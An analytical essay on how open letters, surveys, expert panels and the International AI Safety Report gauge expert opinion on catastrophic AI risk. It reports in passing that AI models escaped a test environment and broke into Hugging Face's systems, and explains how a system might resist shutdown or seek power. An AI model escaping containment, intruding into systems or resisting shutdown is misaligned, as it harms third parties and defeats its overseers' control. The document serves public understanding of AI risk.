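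The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first saw the text when asked to sign it, and some later said they did not agree with all of it.

Somebody shared the letter on social media before its launch, and people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. The Future of Life Institute now confirms every signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each name. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration of support. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures.

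The letter is the only one of the four texts with references. Its footnotes cite about a dozen works to support the claim that AI can pose profound risks, but the letter does not assess them or discuss contrary research. One is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days of the letter's launch, the four researchers publicly rejected it. They argued that it dwelt on imagined future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing with automated systems.

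No company paused. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4", and the institute later suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computing power. It also said that UNESCO had used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics.

### The one-sentence statement, May 2023

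On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, and proposes no policy.

The list of signatories was more striking than the text. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, notes that executives from Microsoft and Google signed but none from Meta did. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

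In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address and called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. Two months later, governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit commissioned an international report. The statement may have helped prompt these steps, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and nobody can separate the two influences.

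### The statement on superintelligence, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute released its next major statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

The institute had sought supporters far outside AI research. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, as signatories alongside Hinton. Five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff also signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign, though both had signed the sentence on extinction.

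The Future of Life Institute defined superintelligence in two ways. The preamble to its *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a standard that a company could reach well before the first.

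Supporters also disagreed about how strong the demand was. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the same sentence as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

The organisers also did not say who would decide whether the condition of scientific consensus had been met. Bommasani found that year that AI had no established mechanism for forming a consensus on policy. Without such a mechanism, a government that adopted the prohibition would not know when to lift it.

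With the statement, the institute released a US poll in which 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Tegmark summed up the results as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the poll had found 5 per cent in favour of the existing lack of regulation, and people who want rules for AI companies may still want their own country to win such a race.

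The statement had more than 50,000 signatures soon after its launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A later total of 71,390 included 5,000 from a petition run by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute's list of its letters has since shown 134,015. No government has adopted the proposed prohibition.

### *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "pace" automated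 AI development.

The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Some reporters missed the distinction, as others had with Hansen's remarks on drought. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opened with the claim that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

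Two non-profit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026), which describes the signatories as verified employees. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the launch-day list as *Pacing the Frontier*. It contains 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the entries (267) give an employer but no name, so outsiders have to trust the organisers' checks on them. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed under their own names, as did Amodei. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later recorded 1,324 signatories.

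The timing probably helped, because the previous week OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within hours of the launch, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. By the end of September both companies had agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. This gives outsiders more information but does not yet provide a way to control the pace of the whole industry.

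### What a signature shows

A signature shows that a person was willing to be associated with a particular text, which can be valuable evidence. The signatures of July 2026, for example, showed that insiders as well as outsiders worried about automated AI research.

It does not show how common that worry is. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees he found on LinkedIn:

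| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the list for company names, so his figure for Google DeepMind may include people from other parts of Google. The signatories also include recruiters and sales staff, not just researchers. Even exact shares would not measure opinion. About 4 per cent of the three workforces signed, and the other 96 per cent could have disagreed, feared for their jobs, disliked one clause or never seen the text. Support could be anywhere from 4 per cent to nearly everyone, and only a survey that also reaches people who would not have volunteered an opinion can narrow that range.

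People also sign for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his name that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. An Anthropic employee said slowing down meant redirecting more research towards safety, not doing less of it. A signatory at Meta wanted more clarity about what pacing meant.

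Supporters of the superintelligence statement also had different concerns. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed because he thinks building it would probably kill everyone. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about systems that imitate people and make money by serving advertisements. Miller's condition of shared standards requires that people who accept the same words mean the same thing by them, and here they often did not.

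The four lists of signatories also overlap, so a reader cannot count them as separate findings. Bengio signed the first three, and Amodei signed the second and the fourth. The three later texts cite no evidence, so a reader has to rely on the signatories' knowledge and cannot tell whether they had looked at the same material.

### The case for a short text

The Center for AI Safety said it wrote only one sentence because experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many people shared the concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A researcher who privately fears a disaster may keep quiet because she expects colleagues to think her foolish, and hundreds of them may be doing the same. With a public list, they can all learn at once that they would not be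 alone, whereas a private survey would have this effect only if its results became widely known.

The argument also applies to competitors. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote beside his signature that coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the companies saw that all the others also wanted to slow down. The silence these organisers describe is plausible, because some climate scientists in 1989 were similarly reluctant to say in public what Hansen had said.

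A longer text would give people more reasons to decline. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised *Pacing the Frontier* for "softpedaling" the danger. It said only that a good outcome was "not guaranteed", when some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others at over 90 per cent. He compared this to engineers who disagreed as widely about a bridge's safety but began by praising the commutes it would allow. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right. People who disagree about the size of the danger, or about whether to act now, could still ask governments to prepare.

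Mowshowitz and Soares are each right about a different use of the statement. Mowshowitz explains how it gained so many signatures, which it may well have needed to start negotiations. Soares shows why an official can learn so little from it. A government deciding whether to spend millions or reorganise an industry has to know roughly how large the risk is, and the signatories did not agree on that.

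### Industry interest and present harms

The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. When a company says its product is powerful enough to end the world, it also advertises that product. Established firms might also gain from strict rules, since they can afford to comply more easily than new competitors can.

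This suspicion applies less to the 2023 sentence than to *Pacing the Frontier*. Hinton had given up his job at Google, and many professors who signed in 2023 had no obvious commercial interest. Everyone who signed the 2026 statement worked for an AI company. These companies compete fiercely, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that this made their agreement striking. But competitors can share an interest in rules that bind all of them. The superintelligence statement has a much wider range of signatories, most of whom have no financial stake in AI, but few of them are experts on it. No list has both many specialists and the diversity of employers and funding that Miller asks for.

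Critics such as Bender and Gebru fear that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, misinformation and other present harms. The Future of Life Institute replied in 2023 that the two concerns were not mutually exclusive, and that it had supported regulation of current systems. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, likewise argued that governments should confront the risk to human existence while dealing with misuse and misinformation.

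That reply leaves open whether attention is limited. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is evidence against the fear of distraction among the public. Legislators' time and foundations' money are more limited than public concern, and the experiments do not show how those are divided.

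### Two papers with many authors

Bengio, Hinton and 23 others, among them the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, made the case at greater length in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024. They argued that companies were racing to build systems that can act and pursue goals with little supervision, and that nobody yet knew how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intended. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety. They asked large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, and asked governments to prepare rules that would take effect automatically if AI reached specified capabilities.

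A critic can dispute one step of such an argument and accept the rest, which is impossible with a single sentence about extinction. She might agree that researchers neglect safety but doubt that autonomous systems will be hard to control. The 25 authors also acknowledged that researchers had no consensus on how to manage the risks, a qualification that no signed statement includes.

The second paper appeared on 28 September 2026. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. In *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) counts 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Dawn Song of Meta. Those from companies signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek technology magazine InfoCom.

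Their argument begins with how much research AI already does. Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed tasks that would take its staff days. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI. Since companies can run many copies of a system, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more workers, and the systems would then help build better successors.

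The main uncertainty is whether progress gets harder faster than the workforce grows. Suppose each improvement of a given size doubles the effective workforce. If the next improvement needs 1.5 times as much work, it takes only three quarters as long as the last one, and progress accelerates. If it needs three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows. Tasks that AI cannot do or shortages of computing hardware could also slow it. The authors conclude, on what they call preliminary evidence, that the feedback could overcome these obstacles.

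They describe three dangers: capabilities advancing faster than society can adapt, humans permanently losing control, and one company or state turning a small lead into a decisive advantage. They recommend that companies report how much of their research they have automated and allow outside audits, and that governments find ways to limit the pace of development and make contingency plans.

Neither paper is an assessment. Nobody commissioned them, the authors joined because they were willing to defend a shared position, and there was no procedure for recording dissent. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has long doubted such scenarios, was not an author of the 2026 paper, which had no formal place for his objections. The authors also stated their confidence without a fixed scale like the IPCC's, so an official could take "preliminary evidence suggests"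 to mean a probability of 10 per cent or of 60.

The Charney report had only nine authors, so the number of authors is not the problem. But the White House had asked for that report, and Manabe and Hansen, whose model results it relied on, did not sign it. Some of the most important numbers in the 2026 paper came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Clark of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI helped write it.

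## What surveys, learned societies and academies say about AI risk

Surveys measure how common concern about AI is among researchers better than signed statements do. In December 2024, about half the AI researchers who answered the best-known survey put the chance of human extinction, or a comparable loss of human power, at 10 per cent or more. But a quarter put it at 1 per cent or less, and nine in ten of those invited did not reply.

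### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. It asked them how likely they thought future AI advances were to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent, from 1,321 responses. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

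Other respondents received slightly different versions of the question, such as one limited to the next hundred years. The medians were all 5 per cent except one, which was 10 per cent. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

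AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the same question as before, the median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across all versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

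The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to guess probabilities in round numbers, so many answers cluster at 5 and 10 per cent. If the share answering 10 per cent or more rises from just under half to just over half, the median moves from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

Newspapers often left out half of the survey question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites headlines from January 2024 that said researchers saw a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered a future in which people survive but are permanently subject to machines, so nobody can tell how much of the combined answer was about extinction.

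The December 2024 respondents also disagreed about what to do. Asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. They agreed more about AI safety research, which 72 per cent wanted to increase. They worried most about nearer dangers, with 83 per cent substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information and 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

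In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Portfolio points out that this does not contradict the other results. A person can think a disaster has a 10 per cent chance and still spend more time worrying about something she sees every day.

### How much non-response could hide

Suppose that 15 per cent of the people invited to a survey reply and that 40 per cent of those hold a certain view. They make up 0.15 × 0.40, or 6 per cent, of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if nobody who did not reply holds the view, to 6 + 85, or 91 per cent, if all of them do. Inviting more people would not narrow this range if the same fraction replied. In the survey of December 2024, which had a response rate of about 10 per cent, the share of those invited who would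 give at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 per cent.

Both extremes are very unlikely, and researchers can narrow the range by finding out how non-responders differ from responders. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that for 2023 her team looked up the details of many non-responders and found that women had replied at about 66 per cent of the overall rate. Women made up about 10 per cent of those invited, and so about 6.6 per cent of those who replied. Even a large difference of opinion between men and women would hardly affect the total. If 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women held the view, the survey would report 38.7 per cent when the true figure was 38.0.

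The team also found that people who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to reply as the average, and those who did reply gave higher probabilities of disaster. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate.

A comparison of this kind cannot detect people who stayed away because of their opinions, since a researcher who found the subject silly and deleted the invitation may have the same sex, degree and employer as one who answered. Grace's evidence on this is indirect. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of people who answered one question finished the survey, so few can have left in protest when they saw the questions on extinction. A small informal poll suggested that about 10 per cent of non-responders might have declined because of their views, though she thinks that is too high. If that estimate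 were right, and none of those people held the view in the example, the figure of 40 per cent would fall to about 37.

Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI, yet their median was also 5 per cent. Worried volunteers therefore did not produce the 2023 median. But these respondents' estimates also deserve the least weight as forecasts, because they had hardly considered the question.

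Estimates can differ far more when respondents select themselves. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the talks was 50.5 per cent, about three times the mean among researchers surveyed in 2023. The organisers had changed the question slightly and asked it more than two years later, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection first among the likely reasons for the difference. Similar caution applies to video interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, which the non-profit Palisade Research released in autumn 2026. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about a half. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety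 researchers are over-represented.

The AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the researchers it surveys.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with what happens. It also surveys "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked both groups how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

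The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' answers under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports the answers without assuming either scenario.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
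|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers are lower than those from AI Impacts, but the questions differ. The panel's question has a deadline and leaves out a loss of human power that kills few people, but it includes disasters that most people would survive. A consistent respondent must therefore think extinction by 2100 no more likely than this catastrophe, unless they imagine a very gradual extinction. The median expert on this panel would presumably put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent or less.

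Forecasters agreed that faster progress would raise the danger because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about how large a disaster would grow. Some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules before a larger disaster occurred. Their low estimates assume that governments will act, so a minister could not reasonably cite them as a reason to do nothing.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

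These respondents did not have to consider one another's views. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, which is closer to how an assessment panel works. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

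A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. That threshold is far short of extinction, and a large fraud or a wave of unemployment could meet it. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85 per cent. The institute's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Only a quarter of that probability fell before 2031, so their chance of such an event by the end of 2030 was about 16 per cent.

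The risks are not independent, since one badly controlled system could cause several kinds of harm. The Delphi study also counted political damage that the institute's question excluded. But some of the gap probably comes from the format. People who judge 24 dangers one at a time may give each a sizeable probability without noticing what the probabilities add up to.

The experts also still disagreed on priorities after three rounds of discussion. When they were asked for their three greatest concerns, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 per cent included, while 23.5 per cent included the concentration of power.

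### Have opinions converged?

The answers to the 2023 extinction question ran from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In December 2024 the middle half of the answers still ran from 1 to 25 per cent, and some respondents again answered 100. The commentator Richard Hanania, who reproduces these figures in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". That is fair about the size of the risk, but it overlooks the large majority in favour of more safety research.

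In a chart of the 2023 results, the band around the forecast for human-level AI is narrower than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this does not mean the predictions had converged. The band is a confidence interval, which shows how precisely the researchers know the average opinion, and it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of respondents. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents, so the band would be about half as wide even if they disagreed as much as before.

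Smaller and more recent surveys have not found agreement either. In autumn 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called it low and the evidence very weak. A third group said that nobody knew enough to give a number, an opinion that cannot be recorded in a survey that asks only for percentages.

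In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the field, and "major risk" could mean many things.

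The wording of questions affects forecasts of when AI will surpass people much more than it affects answers about extinction. In December 2024, respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. They gave the same chance that every *occupation* would be automated by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, and the 56-year gap shows how loosely some researchers hold these opinions. Wording also changed the results in surveys of climate scientists around 1990.

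Close agreement alone would not settle the matter. In the paper on large language models, 241 models answered the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Developers train these models on much the same text, which probably includes reports of the survey. The agreement therefore has an obvious explanation other than knowledge, and Miller asks people to rule out such explanations.

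### What separates the camps

People in the field call a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists well-known estimates of 0 per cent by Yann LeCun, about 50 per cent by Geoffrey Hinton, and almost 100 per cent by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to find out why their views differ so much. One group regarded AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. Seventy-eight per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But many did not know the arguments for those risks, and the respondents least familiar with the arguments were the least concerned.

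Only 21 per cent, for example, had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. A system built to cure a disease and one built to make money would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if switched off. Either might therefore resist being switched off, even though nobody had given it the goal of surviving.

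Field suggests that unfamiliarity with such concepts makes experts less worried. Lack of worry could equally explain the unfamiliarity, because people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it. His result also seems to conflict with Grace's, in which respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. But the two studies measured different things. Someone may have thought a good deal about how AI will affect society without ever coming across the technical literature on control.

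### The case against the extinction claim

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that AI had a greater than 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction within a decade (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to claims of this kind. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments" (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

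Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a more detailed version of this objection in a 2024 essay. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, or on a well-tested theory of what causes them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that neither exists for extinction by AI, so any probability given for it is a personal feeling stated with misleading precision. They concluded that governments should not base policy on such estimates.

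Grace accepts much of this. She treats the survey answers as rough estimates that justify closer study, not as reliable forecasts. But she argues that governments cannot avoid guessing at a technology's harms and benefits when they decide whether to restrict it or speed it up, even if they never write down a number. The surveys have also refuted the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Her reply is a reason to fund research, but it is much less help in deciding whether a 10 per cent estimate justifies halting an industry.

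Some steps in the argument that AI could cause human extinction can also be tested. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents pursuing a goal can do serious damage that nobody asked for. The incident is weak evidence about whether such behaviour could grow into a threat to everyone.

LeCun has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and have a poor grasp of the physical world. He also thinks that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build safeguards into whatever replaces today's systems. The usual reply to his point about domination is instrumental convergence, the argument that a capable system might seek power as a means to other goals, even without a desire to dominate. But that argument does not show that engineers will fail to prevent such behavior,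 and LeCun's confidence rests mainly on the engineers.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, because institutions such as hospitals, banks and armies adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that a capable system does not automatically become powerful, since people decide what it may do and can improve audits, monitoring and other controls as it spreads.

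David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, fears that people will give that power away themselves. He told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war. This is a good reason to doubt that caution will prevail without effort. But it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to regulate how people use AI.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one of the most common scenarios, that AI will create a deadly virus. After a virus is designed, somebody must still assemble it in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right surroundings. If that were simple, he said, "drug design would be very easy".

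Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered in the same article that a superintelligent system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Nate Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory. Larsen and Soares explain who or what would carry out the steps, but Xing's objection is that the steps would probably fail. To overcome it, they have to assume that the system would be far better at biology than any human team, which is what the two camps disagree about.

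### Learned societies and academies

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an international society of AI researchers, published a panel report on the future of the field in March 2025. The panel covered 17 subjects, including ethics and safety, and surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. That opinion predates much of the recent progress. More relevant to the signed statements, 70 per cent opposed halting research on general intelligence until there was a way to control it fully. The report treats safety as a research problem but does not adopt an estimate of extinction risk.

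*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies report, examined whether AI makes it easier to create biological weapons, one possible route to catastrophe. It concluded that the tools then available could help design toxins and other fairly simple molecules, but not a new virus that could reproduce itself. By September 2026, the Los Angeles Times had reported that AI had helped scientists design new viruses. This shows how quickly an academy's finding about AI can go out of date, although it does not mean that anyone could design a virus capable of starting a pandemic. The Charney report, by contrast, estimated a physical quantity that stayed the same while scientists studied it.

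The Royal Society's *Science in the Age of AI* (2024) deals mainly with how AI is changing research, for example by making results harder to reproduce. The science academies of the G7 countries issued a joint statement the same year on AI and society in general. Neither document endorses a specific finding about extinction risk, whereas the academies' 2001 statement on global warming endorsed one about its cause. This does not mean the academies have rejected the warnings about extinction, just as the US academy did not reject climate science by staying out of the 2001 statement.

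Scientists connected with the Chinese Academy of Sciences have been more outspoken as individuals. Zeng Yi, who works at its Institute of Automation, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Andrew Yao, a member of the academy, co-wrote the 2024 paper in *Science* on extreme risks. Their involvement shows that the concern extends beyond Western companies and universities, but neither man was speaking for the academy.

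## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel on AI

Academies have so far avoided specific findings on the most serious risks from AI, but two international groups of experts have examined those risks at the request of governments. The International AI Safety Report began with a summit in 2023 and has appeared in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025, published a preliminary report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Unlike the IPCC, neither group asks governments to approve the text of its assessments.

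### The Bletchley mandate and the interim report

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park, England, for the AI Safety Summit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their declaration named misuse, control problems and cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI. The governments wanted a shared scientific account of such risks, and Bengio's group had six months to write a first version.

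The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out in May 2024 as an interim report on general-purpose AI, systems that can perform many kinds of task. Seventy-five experts contributed. Sixteen formed the writing group, and about two dozen others served as senior advisers. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated one member of a separate advisory panel. The United States chose Saif Khan, a Department of Commerce official, and China chose Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Several other nominees were professors, and Japan's worked for Sony.

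The nominees advised on the scope and commented on the full draft, but the writers had full discretion over the text under Bengio, who bore ultimate responsibility for it. The British government supplied the secretariat, published the report and agreed that the scientists should have complete independence. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it, so a government could back the report without accepting any particular finding.

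The contributors disagreed about a good deal. The senior advisers included Stuart Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on its pause letter, and Arvind Narayanan, who distrusts numerical estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor helped write the next edition. The involvement of Narayanan and Kapoor is some assurance that the project did not recruit only people who were already alarmed, much as Richard Lindzen's authorship was for the IPCC.

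AI research moves so fast that Bengio's group accepts high-quality work that has not been peer-reviewed. A source should make an original contribution, describe its methods, discuss objections in good faith and state its limitations. The group also looks for influence in the scientific community, but this is a weaker safeguard because an influential preprint can be wrong.

The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk beside references that an AI company published itself and preprints with mostly company authors. Of the 44 works it cites on loss of control, six have one. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has no asterisk, presumably because it appeared at a peer-reviewed conference. Counting asterisks therefore underestimates how much of the evidence comes from companies.

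### Later editions and their supporters

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), appeared in January 2025, ahead of an AI summit in Paris. The group followed it with two short updates that autumn, one on new capabilities and one on safeguards. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026.

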